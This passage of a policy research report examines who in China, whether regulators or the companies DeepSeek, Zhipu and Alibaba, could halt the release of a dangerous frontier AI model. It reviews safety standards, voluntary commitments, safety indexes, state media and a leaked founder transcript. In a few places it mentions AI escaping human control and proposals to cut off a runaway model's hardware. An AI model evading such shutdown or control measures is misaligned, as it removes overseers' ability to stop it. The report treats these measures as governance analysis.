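A more serious objection is that the review may not cover the dangers that would justify stopping a frontier model. Of the 31 risks listed in the national standard, 17 concern political and other prohibited content or discrimination, 12 concern commercial violations and individual rights, and 2 concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields. None is specifically about helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping human control.

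The scoring would also be a poor fit for catastrophic risks. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of the listed risks. A company's test bank needs at least 2,000 questions, but it can have as few as 50 on a given type of prohibited content. If testers used a whole bank of 2,000 questions, a model that failed all 50 on one risk and passed the rest would score 97.5% and pass. That may be tolerable if the failed answers are rude, but not if they give working instructions for a weapon.

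The Carnegie Endowment reports that the internet regulator's specialist teams focused their audits on how models answered politically sensitive questions. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that China's current rules mainly target content and security harms, not catastrophic risks, though they note that a February 2024 version of the safety requirements told developers to pay attention to AI that could replicate itself, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons.

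Still, regulators can look beyond content. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* explains that the July rules target emotional dependency itself, regardless of what a chatbot says. State-affiliated researchers can also test for some dangerous capabilities. Zhang and colleagues describe a November 2025 report by a government-affiliated institute that evaluated fifteen code-generation models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. If the regulator received a result like that before a chatbot launched, it could probably find legal grounds to intervene, since the standard's list includes endangering national security. But the filing doesn't clearly require anyone to produce such a result.

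Officials also have influence that no AI rule describes. The Carnegie Endowment cites reports that Zhejiang's provincial authorities screened DeepSeek's potential investors and that some employees handed in their passports. Officials with that kind of influence could probably delay an open-weight release by asking, without a public legal basis, and outsiders would struggle to prove that they had done so.

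### Proposals for emergency powers

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that set four severity levels for emergencies involving generative AI services. According to Zhang and colleagues, these documents cover preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. They do not appear to give a named agency the power to stop a model from being released.

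Zhang and colleagues propose that the generative AI filing should also require a developer to have a frontier safety policy, which sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and its model to pass tests for dangerous capabilities. The regulator could then refuse a chatbot because of its model's capabilities as well as its outputs. But if the filing kept its present scope, a developer could still use the model internally or publish its weights without these tests.

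Their suggestions for responding to an emergency go further, and include suspending public and internal access to critically dangerous models and having computing providers cut off a runaway model's hardware. They also suggest writing safety policies and tests into a future national law, which could cover developers whether or not they run a public service. They acknowledge that the scheme would depend on good tests and on companies reporting their own results honestly.

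The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, recommends similar precautions for risks that are widespread and hard to reverse. Developers would test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, and people would keep the option to roll back or shut down a system. The recommendations are not binding, and rollback and shutdown would not work for models whose weights have been published.

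## What did companies promise when they signed safety commitments, and who must act on it?

In one document, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all promised to put someone in charge of AI safety and to test their models before releasing them, but not to hold back a model that fails. Zhipu made that further promise in a separate international pledge, but by July 2026 it had apparently not published the framework that should have explained how it would keep the promise.

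These pledges are voluntary, unlike the filing that the regulator requires. They also apply to models that a developer releases only as open weights, which the filing requirement probably doesn't cover.

### The six AIIA commitments

The main Chinese pledge is the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), or AIIA commitments for short. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, drafted them through the alliance, according to its own governance report, *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026). There are six:

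| Commitment | What the company promises | Bearing on a release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety teams and risk management | Designate a leader for AI safety, set up specialist teams, define risk baselines, take appropriate measures when open-sourcing | Direct, but with no rule for a model that exceeds the baseline |
| 2. Model testing | Red-team models before releasing or updating them | Direct, but with no pass mark |
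| 3. Data security | Guard training data against poisoning, encrypt operational data, control access | Little |
| 4. Infrastructure security | Monitor hardware and software, run penetration tests, prepare for incidents | Mostly after deployment |
| 5. Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Affects what the company publishes, not whether it publishes |
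| 6. Frontier research | Study the risks of agents and robots, share the findings | None |

The promise to designate a safety leader comes closest to identifying who can stop a model release. But a company can keep that promise without naming the leader publicly or giving them any power over releases. The leader could be the chief executive, who can stop any release, or a compliance manager who reads the test reports after launch.

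Each company sets its own risk baselines, which are a kind of threshold. The English text calls for "realistic" baselines. A 2025 successor document repeats the clause, and its Chinese wording is closer to "suited to actual needs". Neither phrase specifies a level of danger, and a company could raise its baseline without telling anyone.

The AIIA commitments do not explicitly require a company to halt the release of a dangerous model. If DeepSeek red-teamed a new model, found that it gave usable instructions for attacking a power grid, and published the weights the next day, it would still have kept the testing commitment. The best argument for an implied duty to halt is that publishing a model known to be dangerous is not an "appropriate" measure for open-sourcing, and so would break the commitment on risk management. However, the company itself decides what is appropriate, and the commitments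 give no outside body the power to overrule it.

The testing commitment gives priority to a large model's general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. It does not mention weapons or cyberattacks. Loss of control comes up only in the research commitment, which lists "uncontrollable elements" among the subjects to study.

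The infrastructure commitment requires companies to assign clear responsibility for responding to incidents, so a company should know in advance who handles a breached server. The commitments don't require companies to establish who decides what to do with a model that fails red-teaming.

None of the six commitments names an officer, sets a common threshold, creates an explicit duty to halt a release, or sets penalties. The promise to red-team still matters, because the law may not require as much. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, summarizes an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing. According to that summary, China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting to the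 government in time.

### Who signed, and what a signature proves

The first seventeen signatories were all companies. Alibaba (China) signed for Alibaba, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology signed for Zhipu, and MiniMax signed through its Shanghai company. The English translation of the list also includes a "Beijing DeepQuest" company. This is almost certainly Beijing DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research, which CSET's translation of a Chinese AI safety standard names as one of the standard's drafters. Moonshot was not among the seventeen. CAICT counted 22 signatories by January 2026 but did not name the five newcomers, so Moonshot may have joined since.

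The legal names matter a little, because a lawyer could argue that the pledge doesn't bind whichever company uploads the weights. DeepSeek's signatory was its Beijing company, while the register that shows Liang Wenfeng's control is for its Hangzhou company. Alibaba (China) is a separate company from Alibaba Cloud Computing, which CSET's translation lists as a drafter of the same standard. That argument would be a poor excuse in practice, since the public and the government surely understood the promises as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's.

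A signature is good evidence that the company took a public position and that someone had the authority to take it. In China that authority usually lies with the legal representative or with whoever may use the company's official seal. Pei Tian was the legal representative of a Beijing affiliate of DeepSeek in January 2025. That affiliate is probably the company that signed. If so, Pei probably had the formal power to sign for DeepSeek a month earlier, though it would be surprising if Liang had not agreed.

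Someone who can sign a pledge for a company can't necessarily stop it from releasing a model. A policy manager with access to the company seal can commit the company to red-teaming but may be unable to make an engineer cancel an upload. An engineer who controls the company's account on the download site could hold back a model for an afternoon but could not sign anything for the company. Inferring a veto from a signature would require another document in which the company forbids anyone to publish a model without its safety leader's approval.

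Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed an October 2025 public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, organised the statement and checked who had signed at eight leading developers. Zhang was the only one of their corporate leaders on the list, and nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had signed.

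Zhang would by default decide whether Zhipu releases a model, so his signature is better evidence of what a decision-maker thinks than a company's name on a list. But it doesn't commit him to stopping any GLM model, because he could support a ban on superintelligence and release every model that falls short of it without contradicting himself.

### Zhipu's stronger promise in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments at an AI summit in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. According to CAICT, the commitments had 20 signatories by September 2025.

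A company that signs the Seoul commitments promises to follow a sequence of steps:

1. It sets thresholds for severe risks, beyond which a model would be intolerable unless the company reduced the risk.
2. It tests its models against those thresholds.
3. If a model crosses one, the company adds safeguards to bring the risk back down.
4. If no safeguards are good enough, the company does not develop or deploy the model at all.

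The last step is an explicit duty to halt, which the AIIA commitments lack. This duty could also block one form of release while allowing another for the same model. Suppose Zhipu found that a new GLM model helped people make a pathogen, but that filters on its servers reliably blocked the dangerous requests. Zhipu could sell access through an API but would have to withhold the weights, because the filters don't come with them.

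The duty to halt falls on the company, which also writes the thresholds that trigger it. Signatories also promise to assign internal roles and responsibilities, but each company chooses who gets them. If Zhipu has never set a threshold for help with pathogens, outsiders can't say that a model has crossed it, so the strongest promise any of the three companies made in these pledges has little practical meaning until Zhipu sets one.

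The drafters of the AIIA commitments probably knew about the Seoul halt clause. Singer finds similar and sometimes identical language in the two documents, and concludes that Seoul directly inspired the Chinese text. If he is right, the drafters copied the parts on red-teaming, transparency and safety teams, and left out the part about not releasing a model. Singer's guess, a reasonable one, is that red lines might have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The Chinese text is more demanding in other places, with stronger commitments on data and infrastructure security and a specific line on open-source models.

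### The framework Zhipu has not published

The Seoul signatories also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Sources disagree about whether Zhipu ever did. In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. A November 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute marks Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress. But in July 2026 the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* stated that Zhipu had no published framework and recommended that it publish one.

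The July 2026 finding is more reliable because it is more recent and agrees with Elmgren and colleagues. The November table relies on companies' own survey answers for some of its other entries, and Zhipu answers the institute's surveys, so the Zhipu entry may repeat what the company reported about itself. It may also refer to a more general safety document. If Zhipu had published a real framework in 2025, the same institute would probably have found it by July 2026.

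Zhipu may well have a written plan. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers whether they had a plan to keep AGI controllable and safe, Zhipu replied that it had an internal one but preferred not to release it because its models had not yet reached AGI. That reason would not justify withholding the Seoul framework, which was due by a set date whether or not anyone had reached AGI. The internal plan might name the person who decides when a model is too dangerous, but outsiders cannot tell.

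The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the most detailed early framework from a Chinese developer. It released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Elmgren and colleagues describe the framework as a detailed process for monitoring and managing severe risks. The two organisations also published tests of Chinese and foreign models. They based the tests on the framework and used evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute.

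Those tests sort models into three zones. A model in the green zone can go ahead with routine monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development or deployment. The AIIA commitments contain no rule of this kind, but this one shows that Chinese organisations can write them. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba are not obliged to use it, however, and somebody inside the company would still have to assign each model to a zone and enforce the result.

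DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but its December 2026 policy apparently brings it closer to meeting them than Zhipu, which promised more than two years earlier to publish something similar.

### What companies reported in 2025

In July 2025, seven months after the first companies signed the AIIA commitments, 18 companies described how they were carrying them out. According to CAICT, they disclosed 43 practices, covering safety team structure, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

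The 43 practices CAICT published are a thin record for eighteen companies and six commitments. They average about 2.4 per company, while one example for each commitment would have meant six per company, or 108 in total. CAICT calls the practices "typical", so it may have published only a selection.

CAICT's report does not list the eighteen companies or reproduce their entries, which are on a separate disclosure website. Some of those entries may name teams or approval steps that the report leaves out. The report mentions DeepSeek only as a model that other organisations run, and it does not mention Zhipu's safety arrangements.

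CAICT says slightly more about Alibaba. It mentions that Alibaba and Tencent have set up organisations for AI safety governance but doesn't name them, although the same passage names the committees and offices at Microsoft and IBM. It also reports that Alibaba manages risk across the whole life of a product, with compliance requirements for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. It gives a release rule for OpenAI, which may deploy only models rated medium risk or below, but none for Alibaba. CAICT thanked Alibaba, among other companies, for helping with the report, so Alibaba probably had a chance to mention a release rule. The lack of one in the report is mild evidence that Alibaba has no such rule or doesn't want to publicise it.

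The report also warns that a small safety department struggles to influence a large corporate group. According to CAICT, AI safety at large companies usually belongs to one business department, while managing AI systems also involves research, IT, legal and compliance staff. CAICT does not say which companies it has in mind, but Alibaba fits the description well. An Alibaba safety leader who fully met the AIIA commitments could still lack the standing to delay a model that Eddie Wu wanted to release.

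CAICT also ran the tests that rated two coding models from the three companies as high risk. ChinAI reports that it rated nine of the other thirteen models as medium risk, three as low risk and one in the safest category. But CAICT anonymised most of the results and did not name the two high-risk models, so outsiders cannot check whether their developers withdrew them, fixed them or did neither. The ratings also don't show who inside the signatory companies had to respond.

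### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute grades leading developers on safety twice a year. Seven experts review public documents and companies' survey answers, and each grade is an average of their marks. The table compares the July 2026 grades with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
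| Overall | D → D- | D- → D- | D → F |
| Risk assessment | D+ → F | D → F | D → F |
| Safety frameworks | D- → D- | F → D- | F → F |
| Governance and accountability | D → F | D+ → D- | D → F |
| Answered the 2026 survey | Yes | No | No |

The three companies received low marks for safety frameworks because none had published one. The institute says their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than any safety leadership by the companies. It also criticises all three for lacking a clear governance structure and a public channel for whistleblowers. Such a channel matters for stopping a release because an engineer who has seen a bad test result needs someone to tell if managers ignore it.

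These findings are less specific to each company than they look. The institute gave Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek identically worded recommendations. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the survey, so the panel judged them only on public material. DeepSeek's fall from D to F on governance does not necessarily mean that the company dismantled anything between the two editions. The 2026 edition used evidence only up to 3 June, six months before DeepSeek published its policy, so the finding that DeepSeek has no published framework is out of date.

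The positive remarks are more useful for finding out who does what. The institute credits Zhipu with some "meaningful incident-response infrastructure" and with measures against threats from models it uses internally. It describes two layers of safety at Alibaba, one in the Qwen model team and one in Alibaba's security team. The security team's staff presumably don't answer to the people who want to launch the model. If the two teams disagreed about a release, somebody above both would have to settle it, and the Index's summary doesn't identify that person.

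Together with what the companies have published elsewhere, this gives a short list of safety bodies:

| Company | Team, committee or plan | Known power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AI Technology Ethics Committee | Must approve some open-weight releases |
| Zhipu | Incident-response arrangements; an unpublished plan for controlling AGI | None known |
| Alibaba | Safety work in the Qwen team; group security team; technology ethics governance committee | None known |

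A published framework would not necessarily show who can stop a release. Google DeepMind has one, but the institute still finds it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. The institute also wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the safety advisory group. According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches a red line. Outsiders could see those changes because the frameworks are public, but they would not know if Zhipu rewrote its internal plan.

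### Were the commitments only symbolic?

Elmgren and colleagues asked whether China's AI safety efforts were serious or "mostly talk". One piece of evidence for "mostly talk" was that important companies, notably DeepSeek, were, they wrote, conspicuously absent from a new version of the AIIA commitments launched at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. If DeepSeek had signed in December and refused to sign again in July, that would suggest it had lost interest.

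A reader commented beneath the article that it was highly misleading. The reader wrote that the supposed second round was a plan for future work, so companies had not signed it yet, and that DeepSeek and other large companies had reported in July on how they were carrying out the original commitments.

The documents mostly support the comment on DeepSeek's absence. Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site, reprinted CAICT's announcement with the full text. The members of the China AI Safety and Development Association launched the new document, which carries no company signatures. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight founding institutions in that association, all of them universities, research institutes or think tanks. Alibaba and Tencent are also missing from the list, so readers can't infer anything about DeepSeek from its absence.

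The new document contains seven commitments written as promises, so "work plan" is not quite the right term. It adds international cooperation and more attention to the misuse of AI in high-risk settings, but no duty to halt. CAICT planned to put it into practice with the existing signatories through further disclosures and testing. The claim that DeepSeek reported on its progress is plausible, because CAICT confirms that eighteen companies did, but the comment is the only source here that places DeepSeek among them.

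Even if the comment is right on every point, it doesn't show that the commitments affect releases. Companies that report on their safety teams and red-teaming are doing more than signing a document, but they could do all of that and still never delay a model. The reports are also the companies' own accounts. CAICT proposes testing and outside cooperation as future ways to make sure that disclosures are truthful, which suggests that nobody was checking them systematically in 2025. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference was still calling for coordinated verification so that others could check whether developers keep their safety commitments.

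The commitments may matter most as a draft of future law. Singer points out that the AIIA organised an earlier industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that its recommendations laid the groundwork for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the clause on designating a safety leader also led to binding rules, regulators could require each developer to register that person and get their approval before releasing a model.

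## What do state media and leaders' own words reveal?

State media coverage helps establish which company leaders met which officials, but it is weak evidence of who decides whether to release a model. The fullest account of how DeepSeek makes decisions comes from a leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng talking to investors. He describes seeking consensus informally and never mentions anyone whose job is to stop a dangerous model from being released.

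### How official is an outlet?

Chinese state media differ a lot in authority, depending on whom they answer to.

| Outlet | Who runs it | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | The central government | Official accounts of leaders' meetings, with names and titles |
| *People's Daily* | The party's Central Committee | The party's position on an issue |
| CCTV | A state broadcaster under the party's publicity department | Footage of who attended and where they sat |
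| Local party papers | Provincial and city party committees | Official visits, local awards, party-building notices |

When a top leader holds a meeting, Xinhua normally issues the standard text and other outlets reprint it. These accounts are very reliable on who attended, their job titles and who spoke, because an editor who wrongly reported that someone had met the premier would be in serious trouble. They are much less reliable on why officials invited someone, or on what people said after the cameras left.

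An editorial in *People's Daily* can show companies what the leadership wants. An ordinary feature about a company has much less authority, even in the same paper. Local papers cover visits too minor for Xinhua, but they also tend to praise local companies.

Not every article in a state-owned outlet is an official statement. Yicai, for example, belongs to a state-owned media group in Shanghai, but its business articles don't represent the government's position. The *South China Morning Post* is not state media. Alibaba owns it, so it has a possible conflict of interest when it covers Alibaba or a rival.

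### Liang at the premier's symposium

On 20 January 2025, Liang attended a symposium where Premier Li Qiang asked for views on the government's draft annual work report. CCTV's pictures showed him among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned conglomerates, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity.

DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, on the day of the symposium, but the timing doesn't show that the government had approved the release. Officials had probably chosen their guests well before then, and the coverage doesn't connect the invitation to R1. Liang was also giving the government advice at the symposium, not receiving it. Li could have objected to R1 there, but the symposium was about a work report and was not a procedure for reviewing models.

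Officials evidently regarded Liang as the person who ran DeepSeek, since they invited him even though Pei Tian was the company's registered general manager and sole director that month. This fits Liang's control of nearly all the votes.

The Jamestown Foundation describes the symposium as one of a series of official recognitions, which it says typically indicate financial and operational support. Officials can threaten to withdraw that support, which may give them some influence. But recognition doesn't show that officials learn about a model before DeepSeek publishes it.

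### Alibaba's and Zhipu's public faces

In February 2025 Liang attended a televised meeting between Xi Jinping and private entrepreneurs. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, sat in the front row. Xinhua named six business leaders who spoke, and neither Ma nor Liang was among them.

Ma's presence was big news because it suggested that he was back in favour after the suspension of Ant's listing. He was the most prominent Alibaba figure at the meeting, but he had left the company's board in 2020 and held no management post, so he had no formal authority over Qwen. Eddie Wu would probably have taken a call from Ma about a model, but the footage is not evidence that Ma ever made one.

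Better evidence comes from the state-backed World Internet Conference in November 2023, where Wu himself announced that Alibaba would soon publish the weights of a 72-billion-parameter model. The Qwen team published them about three weeks later. An executive who announces a release in advance has presumably approved it, or at least knows that someone has. This modestly supports the inference that important Qwen releases reach Wu, but it doesn't show what would have happened if a safety team had objected during those three weeks.

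The press didn't identify anyone from Zhipu in the footage of Xi's meeting. Yet the state's known stake in Zhipu when the company listed was far larger than its stake in DeepSeek. Attendance at these meetings is therefore a poor guide even to the state's financial interest in a company.

Media profiles can also direct readers to the wrong person. *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026), by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, presents the founders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot as the people leading their companies. For Zhipu, it names Tang Jie, but Tang isn't on the board, and the chief executive, Zhang Peng, would by default decide on releases.

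### The researcher who took Liang's place

Liang has rarely appeared in public since the meeting with Xi. Digital Today, a South Korean technology site that relays reporting by the *South China Morning Post*, describes the senior researcher Chen Deli as DeepSeek's new public face. In November 2025 Chen took Liang's place at a state-backed industry event and shared the stage with executives from other companies.

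Chen was fairly pessimistic, warning that AI could eventually automate most jobs. He wanted AI companies to act as whistle-blowers by alerting people to the jobs most at risk. His remarks show that the organisers of an official event were willing to let a DeepSeek employee discuss serious social harms. But this kind of whistle-blowing means warning people about a technology that is coming anyway, and Chen didn't propose holding back a model.

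Chen's technical role is better evidence of his influence than his speech. He has worked on V3, R1 and V4, and when V4 came out he posted that the team was sharing the results after 484 days and would stick with open source. Someone that close to a launch could probably raise concerns about it, but Digital Today calls him a researcher and mentions no safety post. DeepSeek signed the AIIA commitments, which include a promise to designate a safety leader, but nothing in this coverage suggests that Chen is that person.

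Hindustan Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s wealth hits $55 billion after fresh funding* relays a Reuters report that the UN Security Council had invited DeepSeek and Moonshot to make statements on AI risks. Such statements would help identify who can stop a release only if the companies explained how they make release decisions.

### Where the Liang transcript came from

In July 2026 a purported transcript of a long, private talk by Liang spread across the Chinese internet. The audience was investors in DeepSeek's first funding round. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese affairs, published an English version translated by the AI model Claude and edited by a human. The translation was based on a lightly edited text that the technology outlet 硅基观察Pro had posted on 23 July.

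Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, hosts a longer version with a preface saying that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, which translates selected questions and answers, has a similar disclaimer. In the Chinese text, Liang says DeepSeek's last release was around the end of April and he expects the next around the end of June, so the meeting probably took place in May or June.

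There are two reasons to think the transcript is genuine. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported one of the transcript's main themes on 22 May, two months before the leak. After the leak, DeepSeek suspended its second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments to investors, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). But Bloomberg, where Fan and Li work, had not verified the transcript, and DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to its questions.

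The Chinese text also contains errors that a forger would have had little reason to invent, which suggests that it came from a real recording. One investor asks about catching up with the "Office" and "MIS" levels. These are almost certainly transcription software's errors for Opus and Mythos, two of Anthropic's Claude models. The Low Down explains "MIS" as Miles, a DeepSeek training framework, but a training framework makes little sense as a level to catch up with.

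So the substance is probably Liang's, but the exact wording isn't reliable enough to support an argument about whether he said "may" or "will".

### What Liang told investors about decisions

Liang says that he doesn't make all of DeepSeek's major strategic, technical and business decisions alone and that his authority rests on consensus. He says he can steer his colleagues a little, but can push something through only if they broadly agree. He doesn't mention a board, a committee, a party branch or a regulator in this account.

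He also says that DeepSeek has no organisation in the usual sense and has never written down the vision that holds it together. Researchers are supposed to have at least half their time for their own ideas. Management directs the rest, and his example is the release of V4, for which the whole company had to divide up the tasks. Whoever assigns those tasks could presumably also cancel them.

If decisions really are made by consensus, a release would be easier to stop than to force through. Publishing a model takes many people's work, but a founder who controls the company can block it by refusing to agree. This would fit the reports that Liang delayed R2 because he was dissatisfied with it. He would probably also hear about problems early, since he follows technical details and joins discussions of training strategy, according to a former researcher quoted in a *Washington Post* account relayed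 by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

Yet Liang had reasons to play down his own power. He was asking people to invest without voting rights, and a founder who listens to his colleagues is more reassuring to them. The decision to suspend the funding round looks much less like one made by consensus. According to Fan and Li, DeepSeek was seeking at least 10 billion yuan and told some backers verbally that they wouldn't be signing in the coming days as expected. If DeepSeek halted a model release the same way, there might be no document for outsiders to find.

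DeepSeek's staff may also have influence. Liang calls keeping the team stable the company's only core interest. He recalls that employees were unhappy when DeepSeek set a high price for one model, and cheered when he cut the price to a quarter. If several leading researchers threatened to quit over a dangerous release, he would have good reason to listen. Digital Today reports that only two of R1's 18 key contributors had left by April 2026, so most of the people who could make such a threat were still there.

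The same influence could make a halt less likely. Liang says the vision uniting his staff requires open source, so withholding weights might upset the people he most wants to keep.

### Open weights, and the missing subject of safety

In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek will keep publishing its models, probably including its strongest, because he sees no clear benefit in keeping them closed. He adds that the company doesn't publish a weaker model while running a better one on its own servers.

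DeepSeek's December 2026 policy is more cautious, because it lets the company pause a release or substitute another version. Liang may have changed his mind after the meeting or left out exceptions that investors didn't ask about. Either way, the later, written policy is the better guide to what DeepSeek now intends.

He describes one new version every two to three months as a comfortable pace. A month-long committee review would take up a third to a half of that cycle. DeepSeek could start the review during training, but the final tests would have to wait for the finished model.

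ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, a Chinese-technology newsletter's analysis of the leaked minutes, observes that the dangers of AGI never come up in the four-hour conversation. Liang doesn't raise them even when he says that the first purpose of each model is to help DeepSeek build the next one, and that he expects models eventually to develop their own successors. He doesn't mention a test result that would make him stop. He does discuss hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, but as a product problem and not a priority.

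Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, highlights Liang's emphasis on "restraint". In the transcript, restraint means taking a limited share of the profits and not chasing every business opportunity. A company could practice this kind of restraint and still release every model it trained.

Liang's omission of safety is only moderate evidence that nobody at DeepSeek was responsible for safety. The investors mostly asked about chips, revenue and technology, and a source had told the *South China Morning Post* in 2025 that DeepSeek tested for frontier risks. But a safety veto would have been relevant to the discussion of how the company makes its biggest decisions, and Liang didn't mention one. If DeepSeek had one in mid-2026, it probably wasn't prominent in his thinking.

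### Why influence over chips and travel isn't a veto

State media seldom report private instructions to companies, so most accounts come from foreign newspapers citing unnamed sources. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. In August the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R2 on Huawei chips, and that technical failures had delayed the model and led DeepSeek to switch back to Nvidia chips for training.

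State media gave a quite different account of the chip story. A feature in the overseas edition of the party newspaper *People's Daily*, 锚定AI普惠“新坐标” (2025), said that more than ten Chinese chip companies had adapted to or begun offering DeepSeek's models. The two accounts could both be accurate, since *People's Daily* reported the public result and the foreign press described the pressure and failures behind the scenes. Readers can check the chip companies' announcements but not the foreign press's unnamed sources.

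If the *Financial Times* was right, official guidance helped delay R2 without anyone deciding to withhold it. That account also makes the delay weaker evidence that Liang can halt a release. He may have been dissatisfied because the training had gone badly, in which case there was perhaps no finished model to hold back.

Advice about chips comes months before a model exists, so officials can't use it to respond to a bad test result. Travel limits have even less bearing on a release, since an engineer can upload weights from Hangzhou. To veto a release, officials would have to know about the model before publication, and the company would have to obey their refusal. Companies that follow advice on chips might well obey a refusal too, but that is a guess, since no public report describes such an order.

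Liang's remarks suggest that even the chip guidance had limits. He told investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 of its new chips, equivalent to only about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones, and that the main reason to buy them was to help Huawei build its software ecosystem. He said that most of DeepSeek's coming purchases would be from Nvidia, and that it could buy some "noncompliant" chips, in ChinaTalk's translation. If this is accurate, DeepSeek was supporting the national goal while buying mostly the chips it preferred.

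He also told the investors that the government "won't give me a single cent", in The Low Down's translation. ChinaTalk reasonably warns against taking this literally. The national AI fund bought shares in the same funding round, though an investment is not a subsidy. He made the remark while explaining why DeepSeek must earn money, and it has no bearing on whether officials could stop a model release.

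### What successful releases leave out

The *People's Daily* feature also shows how state media select their facts. It praises DeepSeek for low costs and for the courage to publish its models, and describes how a district government in Shenzhen used R1. It gives the number of generative AI services that had completed the regulator's filing, but not the number that had failed. It quotes Liang on open source, but his remark about OpenAI closely matches one that Reuters traces to his earlier interviews, so the article is poor evidence of what he thought in 2025.

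State media sometimes report on companies withdrawing features, as they did when Doubao and Qwen dropped their custom agents, but that story showed regulation working. A report that a celebrated company had built a model too dangerous to release would be much less welcome to the company and to officials who had praised it.

A simple calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose the chance that a Chinese developer has secretly halted a model on safety grounds is 50%, and that state media would report such a halt one time in twenty. Hearing nothing from them should lower the estimate only slightly:

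(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 49%

Both starting figures are made up, but the result depends mainly on how likely a halt is to become news. If foreign reporters would uncover half of all halts, a lack of reports would lower the same 50% to about 33%. They heard about R2's delay when customers and competitors were waiting for the model. They would be much less likely to hear about a halted model that DeepSeek had never mentioned outside the company.

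## How strong is the case for each company when the records are combined?

The case is strongest for DeepSeek. It has a written rule that a committee must approve some open-weight releases, and its founder has reportedly held back a model before. For Zhipu and Alibaba, the records point to executives who could probably stop a release, but no public rule gives them that authority. Combining the records takes care because some are much stronger evidence than others and many repeat the same source.

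### How much one record should change a belief

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a record supports a claim, such as that a certain body can veto a release. It is the probability of finding the record if the body has a veto, divided by the probability of finding it if the body doesn't. A ratio of 1 means the record is equally likely either way, so it isn't evidence for or against a veto.

The calculation uses odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20% belief has odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The rule for updating is:

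new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that the party organisation at an AI company can veto releases, and then finds proof that the company has a party organisation. Suppose also that researchers could find such proof at 99% of companies where the party has a veto and 95% of companies where it doesn't (all these percentages are invented). The proof is then 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, times as likely if the party has a veto. Multiplying the odds by 1.04 raises them from 0.25 to 0.26, so the researcher's estimate rises from 20% to about 21%.

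Suppose the researcher again starts with a 20% belief that a safety committee has a veto, then finds a record that the committee ordered a halt. Such records would be rare even at companies with powerful committees, because most halts would stay private. If, to use invented figures again, researchers would find one at 30% of companies where the committee has a veto and 1% of companies where it doesn't, the ratio is 30, the odds rise to 7.5, and the belief rises to about 88%. The remaining 12% allows for cases such as a founder who made the decision himself and announced it in the committee's name.

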